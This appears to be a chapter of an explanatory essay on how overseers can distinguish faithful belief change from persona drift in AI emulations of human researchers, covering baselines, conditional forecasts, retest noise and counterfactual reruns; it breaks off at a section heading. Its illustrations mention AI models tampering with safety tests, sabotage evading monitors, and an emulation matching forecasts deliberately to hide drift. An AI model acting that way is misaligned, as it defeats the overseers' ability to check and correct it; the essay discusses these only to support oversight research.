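Researchers who analyse the same data can still differ in how strongly they believe a hypothesis afterwards. In a many-analysts project, independent teams analyse one dataset to see whether their choices lead to the same result. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, sent a follow-up survey to 120 teams that had examined whether religious people report higher well-being. All but three teams had found that religious people do. Of the 42 teams that answered, 45 percent considered the hypothesis more plausible after their analysis than before, 10 percent less plausible, and 45 percent equally plausible.

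The 10 percent is four teams, and only a third of the teams answered, about a year after the work, so the exact shares mean little. The scale had four steps, so a team already at the top could not rise and a small shift would not show. Most teams had also expected the result, with 31 of the 42 agreeing with the hypothesis beforehand and 40 afterwards. Even so, an overseer cannot tell much from the mere fact that an emulation changed its view or kept it, because real teams with the same dataset and nearly the same finding did each about as often, and a few moved in the wrong direction.

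A famous case of researchers refusing to change their minds comes from the Moon landings. Ian Mitroff, then at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, realised that the Apollo missions would give seemingly decisive evidence, on known dates, to scientists who had already published theories about where the Moon came from. The collection guide to his papers, the American Institute of Physics' *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists, 1969-1972* (2008), lists 43 scientists, each of whom he interviewed four times between Apollo 11 and Apollo 16. Each time, he asked how probable they thought the various hypotheses were. *On Evaluating the Scientific Contribution of the Apollo Moon Missions*, a paper from the same study, covers 42 of them and measures the change in their beliefs with information theory, the mathematics of how much a message reduces uncertainty.

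Mitroff asked the scientists which of their colleagues were most committed to a pet theory and least likely to let the Apollo data change their minds, and he describes their answers in his report to NASA, *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*. Three names came up repeatedly. Mitroff keeps them anonymous, and reports that over three years the other scientists saw virtually no shift in the positions of any of the three on the hypotheses they had long been associated with.

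This measures reputation, and the people who supplied it had already picked out these three as the ones who would not change their minds. Keeping a favourite theory was not obviously foolish either, since a scientist could look at the same rocks and find no compelling reason to drop it. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the lunar expeditions, quotes a contemporary verdict that the rocks had ruled out an origin in the Earth without pointing to any other, and that the Moon's origin was as much a mystery as before Apollo.

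The same colleagues named these three as the outstanding scientists of the programme, extremely creative and the best at leaping from incomplete data to a bold theory. They thought the scientist at the other end of Mitroff's scale, who was careful and stayed close to the numbers, was the most typical of the field. A laboratory choosing a researcher to emulate will probably want one of the outstanding three. If the emulation then politely revised its opinion after each mission, it would look better behaved than the original, but it would have lost one of his most recognisable traits.

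Some of Mitroff's scientists did eventually shift their views. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, gave interviews in every round. In *The Capture Hypothesis of the Origin of the Moon*, Urey (1966) had discussed the idea that the Moon formed elsewhere and was caught by the Earth's gravity. Eleven years later, in *The deficiency of siderophile elements in the Moon*, Urey and Okeefe (1977) called it logical to consider that the Moon had formed from the Earth's own mantle, after the iron-loving elements had sunk towards the core. (The co-author, John O'Keefe, was another of Mitroff's interviewees.) Considering a hypothesis is not the same as adopting it, but an emulation that had only Urey's writings up to 1966 and reached the mantle hypothesis by itself would still look like a clear case of drift, especially as others thought the rocks had already ruled that hypothesis out.

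### The original's future is a range

The spread between different psychologists does not directly measure how much one psychologist's own future could vary, but that future must vary too. Ines, the invented researcher of the earlier examples, might end at 0.30 or 0.45 after a null result, depending on which paper she happens to read the week after, whom she meets at a conference, and whether she has time to think on the day the result arrives. Nobody can measure this spread because her life runs only once, but an emulation can be run many times, and each run is one draw from a range. The legitimate changes are those that fall within the range of where the original researcher could have ended up.

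Suppose, as an illustration, that the possible answers of the psychologist who would end at 28 on average after a failed replication have a standard deviation of 20 points. That is somewhat less than the 25 that McDiarmid found across people, because his figure mixes different people, experiments and starting beliefs. If the answers follow a bell curve, which is a crude assumption near zero, she would answer 5 or lower about one time in eight. Such an answer would be unusual, but far from proof of persona drift.

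A single comparison is weaker still if the emulation can only be compared with what the real psychologist actually did, because her answer is also a single draw from the curve of her possible answers. Two copies of her, working independently on the same material, would differ by 23 points on average, which is as far as the emulation's 5 is from the curve's average of 28.

Repeated runs show a shift more clearly than a single run does. Suppose ten runs of the emulation, all starting from the same point with the same evidence, give answers that average 5. The average of ten faithful draws would have a standard deviation of about 6 points (20 divided by the square root of 10), so 5 would be more than three and a half standard deviations below 28. That would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times, so the emulation as a whole has moved, however one judges any single run.

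The spread across runs is also informative. Ten emulations that all land between 27 and 29 have the right average, but they are more alike than ten versions of the real person would be, and they will never take an unlikely path that she might have taken. This lack of variation is harmless when forecasting her considered opinion, but it is a flaw in a project whose value lies in the unlikely path, even though each answer looks faithful on its own.

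The width of the range is a matter of judgement, and an overseer who can choose it after seeing the answer can excuse anything. A range of 20 points makes 5 tolerable, while a range of 8 makes it nearly impossible. The original researcher can help by giving a forecast with a best guess and limits she would be surprised to exceed.

### Reasons that are not evidence

Factors other than evidence also change researchers' minds. Mitroff reports that the scientists he studied could hardly discuss a theory without talking about the person who held it, often in terms he called slanderous. They told him that they looked for data to support their own theories and tried to knock down their opponents' theories. Nearly all of them laughed at the idea of the unbiased observer. Many defended commitment as useful because it supplied the energy for difficult work, and because a scientist without it would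 leave one side of the argument unheard. One said that a good scientist will change his theory if the weight of evidence goes against it, but also said that he himself unconsciously gives less priority to data he doesn't like.

McDiarmid's results seem to contradict this. He found little sign that psychologists turned against a replication's methods when its result was unwelcome, and personal investment barely kept them from changing their minds. He and Mitroff probably got different results because they studied different situations. McDiarmid's psychologists were mostly judging other people's experiments, in a questionnaire, for a gift card, and he suspects that some guessed the purpose and took care to appear open-minded. Mitroff's Moon scientists were talking about theories that carried their own names. An emulated researcher working for months on the original researcher's programme is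 in a situation much closer to theirs.

A rule that only evidence may change the emulation's beliefs would therefore make it unfaithful to most people it emulated. If Ines stays loyal to one method because a former student's career depends on it, and abandons another because she is sick of arguing about it with the same two critics, an emulation that did neither would be an improved version of her. The overseer may prefer that version. That choice is legitimate if someone, ideally Ines, makes it openly at the start, since it changes what the emulation should match. Making it afterwards would let the overseer relabel drift as improvement.

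Fatigue raises a harder question, because an emulation may not tire. Drift is defined by what the original would do given the same experience, but it is unclear whether three months without sleep or holidays, at several times human speed, is an experience she could have had. The only workable answer is a convention. The overseer can count the original's temper and allegiances as part of her, since they govern how she reads evidence, but leave out her body, because otherwise the emulation would have to pretend to be tired. Under this convention, an emulation whose standards slip in month three is drifting, even though Ines's would have slipped too.

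One of the Moon scientists also told Mitroff that nobody listens to neutral statements, and that "the statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in." A model that learns a researcher from her published papers learns her public statements, so it may start out surer of her theories than she ever was. If it later becomes less sure, it may be moving towards her actual views. In the terms of the previous section, the initial error, O_0 − M_0, would then be shrinking, but the change would lower the emulation's consistency score.

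### Imitating people or imitating good reasoning

One objection to reproducing human weaknesses faithfully is that it would only produce another stubborn scientist. Clymer's 2025 *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* responds to a similar worry, that an AI trained by confused people will only reproduce their confusion. He proposes training for truth-seeking. Human graders would score how an AI system revises its beliefs, for example whether it identifies the important uncertainties, on questions they have no strong feelings about. He suggests using the effect of student loan policy on university enrolment and avoiding gun control. The graders would not need to know the right answer, only to recognise a good move towards it. Clymer compares them to sweepers in curling, who guide the stone without pushing it. Developers could check the result by withholding everything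 written after 2020 and seeing whether the system discovers what people discovered later.

Clymer admits that graders' politics influence their grading, so he offers a fallback. Developers could train systems to simulate how the most reasonable people from every ideological camp seek the truth, then let the simulations research and debate for a long time. He argues that, to the extent the simulations are faithful, trusting them is by definition at least as good as trusting the people they imitate.

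The two halves of this plan use different standards. Graders who reward good updating apply the evidence standard, so they would prefer an emulation on 5 to one on 28. Imitation follows the conduct standard, which favors 28. For Clymer the conflict is harmless, because he wants better conclusions than people would reach and does not mind whose they are. But the words "by definition" apply only to the imitation half. An emulation inherits the trust its original has earned only while it does what she would have done. Once it reasons better than she does, it needs other proof that it is reliable. Human overseers can't supply that proof on the questions that matter most, which is why they wanted emulations.

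A commenter named Jeremy argued that training a system to look as though it updates virtuously yields outputs that look virtuous, and that it still takes time and expertise to tell which of them really are virtuous. He also doubted that faithful simulation would be available. He said current methods learn long tasks badly without frequent feedback, and that if developers could simulate people exactly, the alignment problem would already be more or less solved.

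Clymer replied that the messy failures his critic described also occur in people. Human institutions whose members have conflicting goals have still tended to move in reasonable directions, and he thought AI systems could be made considerably better aligned than most humans. Jeremy answered that people are not stable when they reflect on what they want. A lawyer realises that he doesn't care about law and becomes a monk, or a monk (Jeremy's own father) realises that he doesn't want to be one and becomes a hippy. We know roughly how people's goals change on reflection, because we have seen it happen many times. An AI system's goals could change in ways that nobody has seen, since training leaves much about those goals unsettled and the strangest outcomes have not been removed by long evolution.

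Both arguments hold up, but they apply over different lengths of time. Over three months, Clymer's is more useful. The range of beliefs a particular scientist might reach about one hypothesis is fairly narrow, her record and forecasts give some idea of it, and an emulation whose beliefs became inhuman would stand out. Over the simulated decades of his chain of emulations, Jeremy's concern matters more, because the range of ways the person might change has widened to include changes of career and values, and the range for the AI system is unknown.

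The exchange also produced an accidental test case. Jeremy recalled that in 2023 Clymer had expected AI systems with narrow, stereotyped skills to be enough to speed up safety research, but was now relying on something much more like full researchers. By his account, Clymer's reasons had changed a great deal and his optimistic conclusion hardly at all, and Jeremy joked that an AI which did this would earn a negative reward for "a bad belief updating process." Another commenter pointed out that speeding up research and handing it over entirely are different goals, so the conclusion may have changed more than Jeremy allowed. If Jeremy was right, though, a faithful emulation of the 2023 Clymer should have kept the optimism and found new reasons for it, and graders who rewarded truth-seeking would have trained that out.

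Finally, Jeremy argued that most groups of people set to work on alignment will at some point decide to do something else. An emulated safety researcher who gave up the subject after ten simulated years might be doing exactly what the original would have done, and the project would fail without any persona drift.

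## Recording the baseline before the project starts

Telling drift from a faithful change of mind requires a record, made on the first day, of what Ines, the original researcher, believed and how she expected to respond to news. She can't reconstruct it in June, because by then she has read the emulation's reports and knows how the experiments came out, and people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Her papers are a poor substitute because they give her conclusions but rarely a probability, and almost never say what result would have changed her mind.

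The emulation's first state can be lost too. A useful snapshot includes the exact version of the model, the prompt, any training data, the notes, the tools and the settings. An overseer who has the model's weights can restart the emulation from that snapshot years later. An overseer who rents the model can do so only while the company keeps that version running, so they should collect far more answers from the emulation at the start than anyone expects to need.

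### A question list in three groups

The overseer and Ines write perhaps a hundred questions and sort them by how far the project should be able to change the answers.

| Group | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that cannot change | Who supervised her doctorate? | The answer, checked against a document |
| Convictions expected to hold | Should a company rely on a safety test tried on only one model? | How strongly she agrees, why, and what she would do in a concrete case |
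| Open questions the project may settle | Will a lie detector trained on one model catch at least half the lies of its successor? | A probability, the limits she would be surprised to exceed, and her reasons |

The facts should come from documents because people misreport even these. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) used three rounds of interviews, two years apart, to estimate how reliably Americans answer the General Social Survey. Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than noise. The median was 0.92 for factual questions and 0.66 for attitudes. It was 0.89 for questions about parents' education and occupations, which for most respondents had long been settled.

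Each conviction needs a question about conduct, because opinions are a weak guide to what people do. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built a simulation of each of 1,052 American adults from a two-hour interview. In a 2026 revision, they also gave the simulations people's survey answers, which improved predictions of attitudes and personality. But in five games played for real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice. So Ines should rate her agreement that one model is too few, and also say whether she would sign off a report based on one model if the deadline were Friday and a second test would take a month.

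The overseer should keep some of the researcher's answers out of the emulation's prompt and training data, because repeating an answer it was given doesn't show that the emulation can predict what she would say. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, and removed 27 survey questions that the interview had already largely covered.

The most informative questions are those that Ines and the persona-free control, the same model when it isn't playing anyone, answer differently. Emulations tend to slide back towards the model's default answers, and a question can't reveal that slide if Ines would give the default answer anyway. The overlap can be large. When Park and colleagues gave a simulation only a person's demographic details, it agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75 percent of the time and with the actual person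 61 percent of the time. With the person's interview and survey answers, the figures were 64 and 73 percent. The overseer should ask the control every question on the list on the first day, and add questions until there are plenty on which it and Ines differ.

The baseline should include a few open questions unrelated to the project, such as whether the major AI companies will agree on a common safety test by 2030. If the emulation's answers to these change as much as its answers about lie detectors, its experiments are probably not causing the changes.

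### Conditional forecasts

For each open question, the overseer lists the experiments the project will probably run, and Ines writes down what she would believe after each of several possible results. The six imagined results that McDiarmid gave to psychologists are a good model. They had effect sizes (d) of −0.15, 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 1.2 and 1.8.

The real result will usually fall between two of the imagined ones, and interpolation fills the gap. Suppose, as an illustration, that Ines would give a claim 20 percent if the effect were 0.05 and 50 percent if it were 0.20, and the experiment finds 0.10. That is a third of the way from 0.05 to 0.20, so her forecast is a third of the way from 20 to 50:

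20 + (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05) × (50 − 20) = 30 percent.

Her limits work the same way. If she would be surprised to end outside 10 to 35 percent at the lower effect, and outside 35 to 70 percent at the higher one, her range at 0.10 is about 18 to 47 percent. An emulation that ends at 40 percent is within that range, while one that ends at 60 percent has moved further than she thought she could.

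The straight line is a guess about how her belief changes between the two points. Someone who considers 0.10 the smallest worthwhile effect might stay near 20 percent until the result reaches 0.10 and then jump. The overseer can check this by asking Ines what result would change her mind, then asking what she would believe given an imagined result on either side of it.

Ines should also judge the planned experiments before they run. McDiarmid had his forecasters rate the quality of each replication plan, and how much it differed from the original study, both before and after the result. With such a record, the overseer can tell whether an objection to a method, from either Ines or her emulation, is long-standing or first appeared with an unfavorable result.

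Someone outside the project has to keep Ines's forecasts, because an emulation that can read them can match them deliberately, and its agreement with her would then not be evidence against drift. The emulation should make its own forecasts on the first day, from the starting snapshot. If these already differ from hers, the emulation began with the wrong update rule, and the difference can't be drift.

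Forecasts fail most badly for results that nobody imagined. McDiarmid already had the unpublished replication results when he chose his six values, so he knew they all fell within the range. Few overseers will have that advantage. Extending the line in Ines's example to an effect of 0.50 gives a forecast of 110 percent. Some surprises can't be expressed as an effect size at all. For example, a training method might reduce the number of lies a model tells only because the model now declines to answer the questions it used to lie about. Ines's forecasts for small and large effects don't show how she would respond to that. If she hasn't yet learned of the finding, the overseer can still describe it to her as one of several hypothetical results and collect a late forecast, but that requires keeping her away from the project's results.

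Five experiments with three possible outcomes each make 243 combinations of results, and nobody will forecast them all. Her forecasts for single results don't show whether a third failure in a row would affect her view more than the first, or less because she had already discounted the method. She may also misjudge herself, as the psychologists in McDiarmid's study did when they underestimated how much good news would change their beliefs.

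Finally, making a forecast could change what the forecaster later believes, for instance by committing her to it. McDiarmid included a group that made no forecasts to check for this. Similarly, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part in one round of a survey changes people's later answers to at least some questions. There is only one Ines, so she can't have a control group, but she can forecast a randomly chosen half of the open questions. The other half will show how she changes her mind when she hasn't made a forecast.

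### How much the answers vary by themselves

Ines may say 30 percent today and 37 percent in three weeks, even if she learns nothing relevant in between. An overseer who doesn't know how large this retest noise usually is will mistake some of it for a fidelity gap. The overseer can measure it by asking her the same questions twice before the project starts.

Park and colleagues recorded a baseline for everyone they simulated. Their participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, along with personality tests, games and experiments, and did it all again two weeks later. The simulations matched people's first answers 68.85 percent of the time, and people matched their own first answers 81.25 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the normalized accuracy, 0.85. They are divided because nobody should expect a simulation to predict a person better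 than she predicts herself. The 0.85 is not the share of answers the simulations got right, since they got nearly a third wrong.

Later work agrees fairly well. In the 2026 revision, which used a newer model and 150 of the questions, simulations built from interviews matched 69.4 percent of people's answers, and adding surveys raised this to 72.8 percent. People matched 79.5 percent of their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports about 0.72 raw and 0.88 normalized for simulations of a different group, 2,058 Americans who had each answered several hundred questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulations with almost identical scores reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85 percent covers questionnaires and tasks and does not follow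 anyone over time. These results are evidence that a simulation can start close to a person, but not that it will stay close for three months.

The overseer should store the raw answers as well as the scores, because a high score can hide an important difference. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compared simulations with their human counterparts in 19 studies, defines accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. An emulation that gives 47 percent where Ines gives 30 also scores 0.83, although the two would probably run different experiments.

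The emulation has its own retest noise, which the overseer can measure by starting many copies from one snapshot and asking each the same question, ideally with varied wording. This takes little effort, but it doesn't measure how much Ines varies. When Park and colleagues ran the newer model's simulations twice, the two runs gave the same survey answer about 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the people they simulated. On individual personality questions, the figures were 91 and 58 percent. An older model, GPT-4o, repeated its answers only 79 percent of the time, slightly less often than people did. Upgrading the model halfway through a project may therefore change the emulation's noise as well as its opinions.

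Suppose, for illustration, that Ines's answers to a question vary with a standard deviation of 8 points and the emulation's with one of 3. If each answers once, the difference between their answers has a standard deviation of √(8² + 3²), or about 8.5 points, from noise alone. Averaging answers from a hundred copies of the emulation lowers this only to 8.0. Also averaging two answers from Ines lowers it to 5.7. A second hour of her time therefore reduces the noise more than any number of extra runs.

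Two answers to one question give almost no information about her noise on that question, so the overseer has to pool many questions. The overseer squares the difference between her two answers to each question, averages the squares, halves the result and takes the square root. An average square of 128 gives the 8 points assumed above. It is best to do this separately for convictions and open questions, because people are probably less consistent about things they haven't made up their minds on. The overseer will later use these figures to set the alarm thresholds.

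Two weeks may be too short a gap. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency with the reliabilities that Hout and Hastings had calculated from the national survey. The two-week correlations averaged 0.81, against 0.73 for the survey, and were higher for 108 of 131 questions, possibly because some participants remembered their first answers. Ines is much more likely to remember what she said about her own hypothesis than a survey respondent is to remember an opinion on road spending. A gap of a month or more, with reworded questions and some filler between them, will give a more accurate figure, provided that she notes anything relevant she read in the meantime.

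### Separating noise from real change with three rounds

The longer the gap between rounds, the more likely it is that Ines has really changed her mind, and two rounds can't separate real change from noise in her answers. A correlation of 0.72 between her January and February answers could mean that her views are fixed but her answers are quite noisy, or that her answers are precise but her views are changing. In 1969, the sociologist David Heise showed that a third round can separate the two, because real change accumulates while noise affects each answer once, however long the gap.

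Call the reliability R, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the stability of the true views from the first round to the second and from the second to the third, meaning the correlation between the true views at those times. The observed correlations between the rounds are then

- r₁₂ = R × s₁₂
- r₂₃ = R × s₂₃
- r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last leaves only the reliability, R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃. The stability over the whole period is s₁₂ × s₂₃, which equals r₁₃² / (r₁₂ × r₂₃). Suppose neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.72, and January and March at 0.576. Then

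- reliability = 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.576 = 0.90
- stability = 0.576² / (0.72 × 0.72) = 0.64

Ines answers quite precisely, and her views really are changing. If they had been fixed, her January answers would have correlated with her March answers at 0.72 as well. Views can also change more in one interval than in another. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) works through a case with correlations of 0.64 over the first interval, 0.32 over the second and 0.256 over both. The reliability is 0.8, but the stability falls from 0.8 in the first interval to 0.4 in the second.

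Surveys calculate these correlations across many people. With a single original, the overseer has to calculate them across her questions, which treats all the questions as equally noisy. The results will also be rough, since with 40 questions a true correlation of 0.72 can easily come out anywhere from 0.53 to 0.84. If r₁₃ came out at 0.50 in the example instead of 0.576, the estimated reliability would be an impossible 1.04. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) warns that the estimates can vary greatly between samples, especially when stability is low, and that small departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly.

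The model assumes that the first round affects the third only through the second. Hout and Hastings obtained an impossible reliability of 10.0 for one survey item, coded confed, about confidence in the federal government. The formula can give 10 only if the first and third rounds correlate at 0.1 or less. This probably happened because the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama between the second and third rounds, so many people who had trusted the government stopped, and others started. Hout and Hastings suggest checking the method on facts that can't change. Their stability should be 1, and if it isn't, the model is probably wrong for these data.

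A model can fit the data well and still give misleading estimates. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, applied a four-round version of Heise's method to the number of articles that 240 chemists published each year from 1965 to 1968, according to a citation index. The model fitted very well, with a reliability of about 0.64 and a stability of about 0.95. If these estimates were right, more than a third of the variation in the counts was clerical error, and the chemists' relative output hardly changed from year to year. Hargens and colleagues did not believe either conclusion. They counted the 1967 articles again in a different index and tried a model in which each chemist had a fairly steady tendency to publish, with good and bad years around it. Under that model, the reliability of the counts was about 0.94. The good and bad years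 were real, but Heise's method had classed them as error because they did not carry over into the next year.

The same could happen with Ines. If she is excited about a new method in February and less excited by March, the formula will treat her excitement as noise, even though that excitement would have determined which experiment she ran in February. The method also misses any change that affects all her answers equally. If she became 10 points more pessimistic about everything, the correlations would stay the same, so the overseer has to look at the averages as well.

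### When the words change their meaning

In March, Ines puts the risk that a new model will tamper with its safety tests at 30 percent. In June, she says 10 percent. She may have become less worried, or she may have changed what she means by tampering. Suppose that in March she counted any tampering, but by June, having seen how often overseers catch it, she counts only tampering that nobody notices. If she still expects some tampering in 30 percent of cases, and expects overseers to miss it in a third of those, her opinion hasn't changed.

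In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in research on programmes to improve organisations, where consultants ask employees to rate their workplace before and after. Alpha change is real change on a scale that has stayed the same. In beta change, people recalibrate the scale, so the same rating no longer means the same thing. In gamma change, they redefine the concept. Ines's narrower use of "risk" is a gamma change. If she had instead taken a forecasting course and realised that she used to say 30 percent for things that happened one time in ten, it would have been a beta change. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* points out that a shifted scale invalidates comparisons of ratings from before and after.

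Health researchers call a related problem response shift. A patient whose illness has worsened may rate her quality of life as highly as she did a year ago because she no longer compares herself with healthy people, or because seeing her family now matters more to her than walking far. Both answers are honest, but the difference between them does not measure the change in her health.

A shift in how an emulation uses a word isn't necessarily drift, since the original might have changed her usage too. But it can hide drift. If Ines and her emulation both say 10 percent in June, but only one of them has narrowed the meaning of the word, the fidelity gap appears to be zero even though they expect quite different things of the model.

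One remedy is to have Ines and the emulation each rate the same example cases at the start and again later. Some cases should be borderline, such as a model that deletes a line from a test log and is caught the same afternoon. If Ines calls this an instance of the risk in March but not in June, she has redefined the term. Other cases should have known odds, such as a model that has tampered in 3 of its last 10 comparable tests. Ines should put the chance that it tampers in the next one at about 30 percent both times, and if she doesn't, she is using probabilities differently.

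The cases have weaknesses. Ines may remember her earlier ratings and repeat them to be consistent. She may use numbers carefully for tidy examples and loosely for her own hypotheses. She may also have changed her mind about a case, which would look like a shift of scale. Using cases far from the project's subject reduces this last risk, but it also tests her use of the word where it was less likely to change.

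The other remedy is to have the researcher re-rate her earlier view in hindsight. In June, the overseer asks Ines what she would have said in March if she had used the word as she does now. If she answers 12 percent, then 18 points of her fall from 30 to 10 percent come from the new meaning and 2 from a real change of opinion. But this relies on her memory of March, which the June evidence has influenced, and people who believe they have learned a lot tend to remember having been more wrong than they were. An emulation can also just base its answer on the 30 percent in its notes.

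Statistical techniques don't remove the difficulty. In *Evaluating Planned Organizational Change* (1980), Terborg proposed one for detecting all three kinds of change, even in a single person. In *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (1982), Terborg compared it with a rival technique and concluded that the rival could lead to serious errors of interpretation.

With the emulation, the overseer can avoid hindsight by restarting the March snapshot, which hasn't seen the project's results, giving it the June definition of risk without anything the project has found since, and asking for a probability. If it answers 10 percent, the emulation has changed its definition of risk but not its opinion. Ines can't be restarted, so the overseer should ask her in March for her probability under both a broad and a narrow definition, and hope that she later adopts one of them.

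## Finding what caused a change

Once the overseer has a baseline, they can ask the emulation the same questions every week and notice when an answer changes. Suppose one question is how likely a monitor that reads an AI model's written reasoning is to catch most attempts at sabotage. Ines's emulation answers 0.70 at the end of April and 0.35 at the end of May. (All figures about Ines and her emulation are illustrative.) The drop is several times larger than retest noise, so something in May caused it.

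### Starting with the log

The overseer should date the change before explaining it. If the system saved a snapshot every night, the overseer can start a copy from any night's snapshot and ask it the question without disturbing the project. A search that starts in the middle of the month and halves the interval each time takes about five rounds. Suppose the copies' answers slide slowly to 0.66 by the night of 8 May, drop to 0.41 by the next night, and then slide slowly to 0.35.

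The log for 9 May contains an obvious possible cause, an experiment in which the monitor missed 14 of 20 planted acts of sabotage. Other causes leave no trace in the emulation's reasoning. The system may have dropped a caveat when it condensed its notes that day, or the company that hosts the model may have switched to a newer version. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes another such cause, in which an agent's persona dropped out of the privileged part of its prompt. The conversation still contained plenty about the persona, but the model no longer spoke as that character. A transcript alone might not reveal this, so the log should keep the model's whole input at every step.

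Asking the emulation why it changed its mind is quick but unreliable. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models answers that supposedly came from a tool or another outside source, and tested separately whether each model could recognise a wrong answer and whether it would use one. On logic puzzles, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. An emulation could therefore write in its notes that a paper is unsound and still change its view because of it. Having another model read the log is also unreliable. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best such judges identify the step that caused an agent's failure only about 14 percent of the time on a standard test.

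### Running the month again

To test a suspected cause directly, the overseer reruns the emulation from the April snapshot with one thing about May changed, and sees what it ends up believing. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of ways to analyse what AI agents do, describes the same approach for any event in an agent's history, which is to delete, replace or neutralise the event and then rerun everything after it.

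The first rerun should change nothing. Hosted models vary between runs even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, as Shah points out, so May might have gone differently a second time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this check in its test of whether models can repair another agent's mistake. The test restores the moment before the mistake, inserts the proposed correction, and lets the agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate, so that the correction isn't credited with recoveries that would have happened anyway. If unaltered reruns of May ended at 0.50 on average, much of the emulation's original fall would have been due to chance.

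The next rerun removes the result of 9 May and every mention of it. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of models judging company filings, replaced a disclosure with a neutral paragraph of the same length and also cut every other passage that repeated the disclosure's distinctive amounts. Starting the rerun from April avoids the mentions already in the emulation's notes, but a colleague's email of 12 May may also mention the result. The emulation may also repeat the experiment, which would give the same result, so the overseer has to control what that experiment returns.

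Removing the result leaves a gap, and a careful researcher might wonder why a planned experiment has no result. Replacing it with a neutral result of similar length, such as a measurement of the monitor's speed, avoids this. Reversing the result, so that the monitor catches 14 acts of sabotage and misses 6, tests whether the emulation responds to the content. If its belief falls with either result, the mere mention of sabotage may be lowering it.

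Shuffling events tests whether the conclusion depends on their order. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gave models the same medical evidence in different orders, and between 29.0 and 52.9 percent of the final outcomes changed, depending on the model. An overseer can only shuffle events that could have happened in a different order, since a follow-up experiment cannot precede the one it follows. People's conclusions also depend somewhat on order. Ines, for example, might have reacted differently to the result if she had read a certain paper the week before.

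The last rerun replaces the month's relevant material with unrelated text of equal length, because even irrelevant text can shift a model's judgement. In the study of company filings, filler about other matters, written in the same accounting and legal prose, shifted the judgements by itself, so the researchers measured its effect separately before using it. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether earlier verdicts bias later ones. Models judged the same items with no history, after a balanced run of verdicts, and after a run that was 90 percent "yes" or 90 percent "no". The bias was no larger after 50 earlier verdicts than after 5. A month in which most of the emulation's unrelated experiments failed could also make it more pessimistic about monitors, so the filler should contain a balance of successes and failures.

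Shah points out that in all these reruns, the emulation chooses different experiments and reads different papers after the altered point. An early event that didn't matter can therefore seem to matter, because rerunning from it also reruns everything that followed. Shah's remedy is to redo the run from each step in turn and attribute the outcome to the latest step at which redoing it still clearly changes the outcome. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the history fixed, editing only the text the model sees at one decision, and comparing repeated answers from the original and edited versions. This takes much less computation than rerunning a month, but the fixed history includes whatever the emulation wrote after 9 May, which already reflects the result. A compromise is to give every rerun the same recorded papers, messages and experimental results, and let the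 emulation respond to them afresh. That also stops a rerun from sending real emails or using real laboratory time.

### The fresh instance and a worked example

The overseer can give the disputed result, and nothing else, to a fresh instance, which is a copy of the emulation from before the project. This shows the effect of the result on its own. Rerunning the month without the result shows the effect of everything else that happened.

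The fresh instance needs to see the result in the same setting as the working emulation did, with the same prompt, note format and question wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had nine models write about the same topics in several settings, including a supposedly neutral one. The neutral setting produced formal, essay-like prose and the most hedged reasoning, and the paper concludes that "no context is itself a context." A fresh instance given only a bare question might lean towards 0.5 for this reason alone.

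Suppose the overseer runs each version of May 20 times and averages the final answers.

| Version of May | Belief at the end (start: 0.70) |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.35 |
| Key result removed | 0.60 |
| Key result replaced by a neutral one | 0.60 |
| Key result reversed | 0.80 |
| Same events, shuffled | 0.37 |
| Unrelated text of equal length | 0.61 |
| Fresh instance, key result only | 0.45 |

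The belief fell by 0.35 in total. Without the key result, it fell by 0.10, from 0.70 to 0.60, so the result accounts for the other 0.25. In the fresh instance, the result alone also lowered the belief by 0.25, from 0.70 to 0.45. Changing the order of events made little difference, and reversing the result raised the belief, so the emulation was responding to what the experiment found.

The remaining 0.10 is more worrying. Unrelated text of equal length lowered the emulation's confidence in monitors by almost as much, so the drop came from the amount of work and not from anything in particular in May. Ines might also have lost confidence in monitors that month, but hardly just from doing a month's work.

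The overseer needs enough runs to detect a loss of 0.10. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between the averages of 20 runs of each version is uncertain by about 0.06 either way, so a loss of 0.10 is distinguishable from zero. With five runs of each version, the uncertainty would be about 0.12, and the overseer could not tell whether the loss was real.

### Why the parts need not add up

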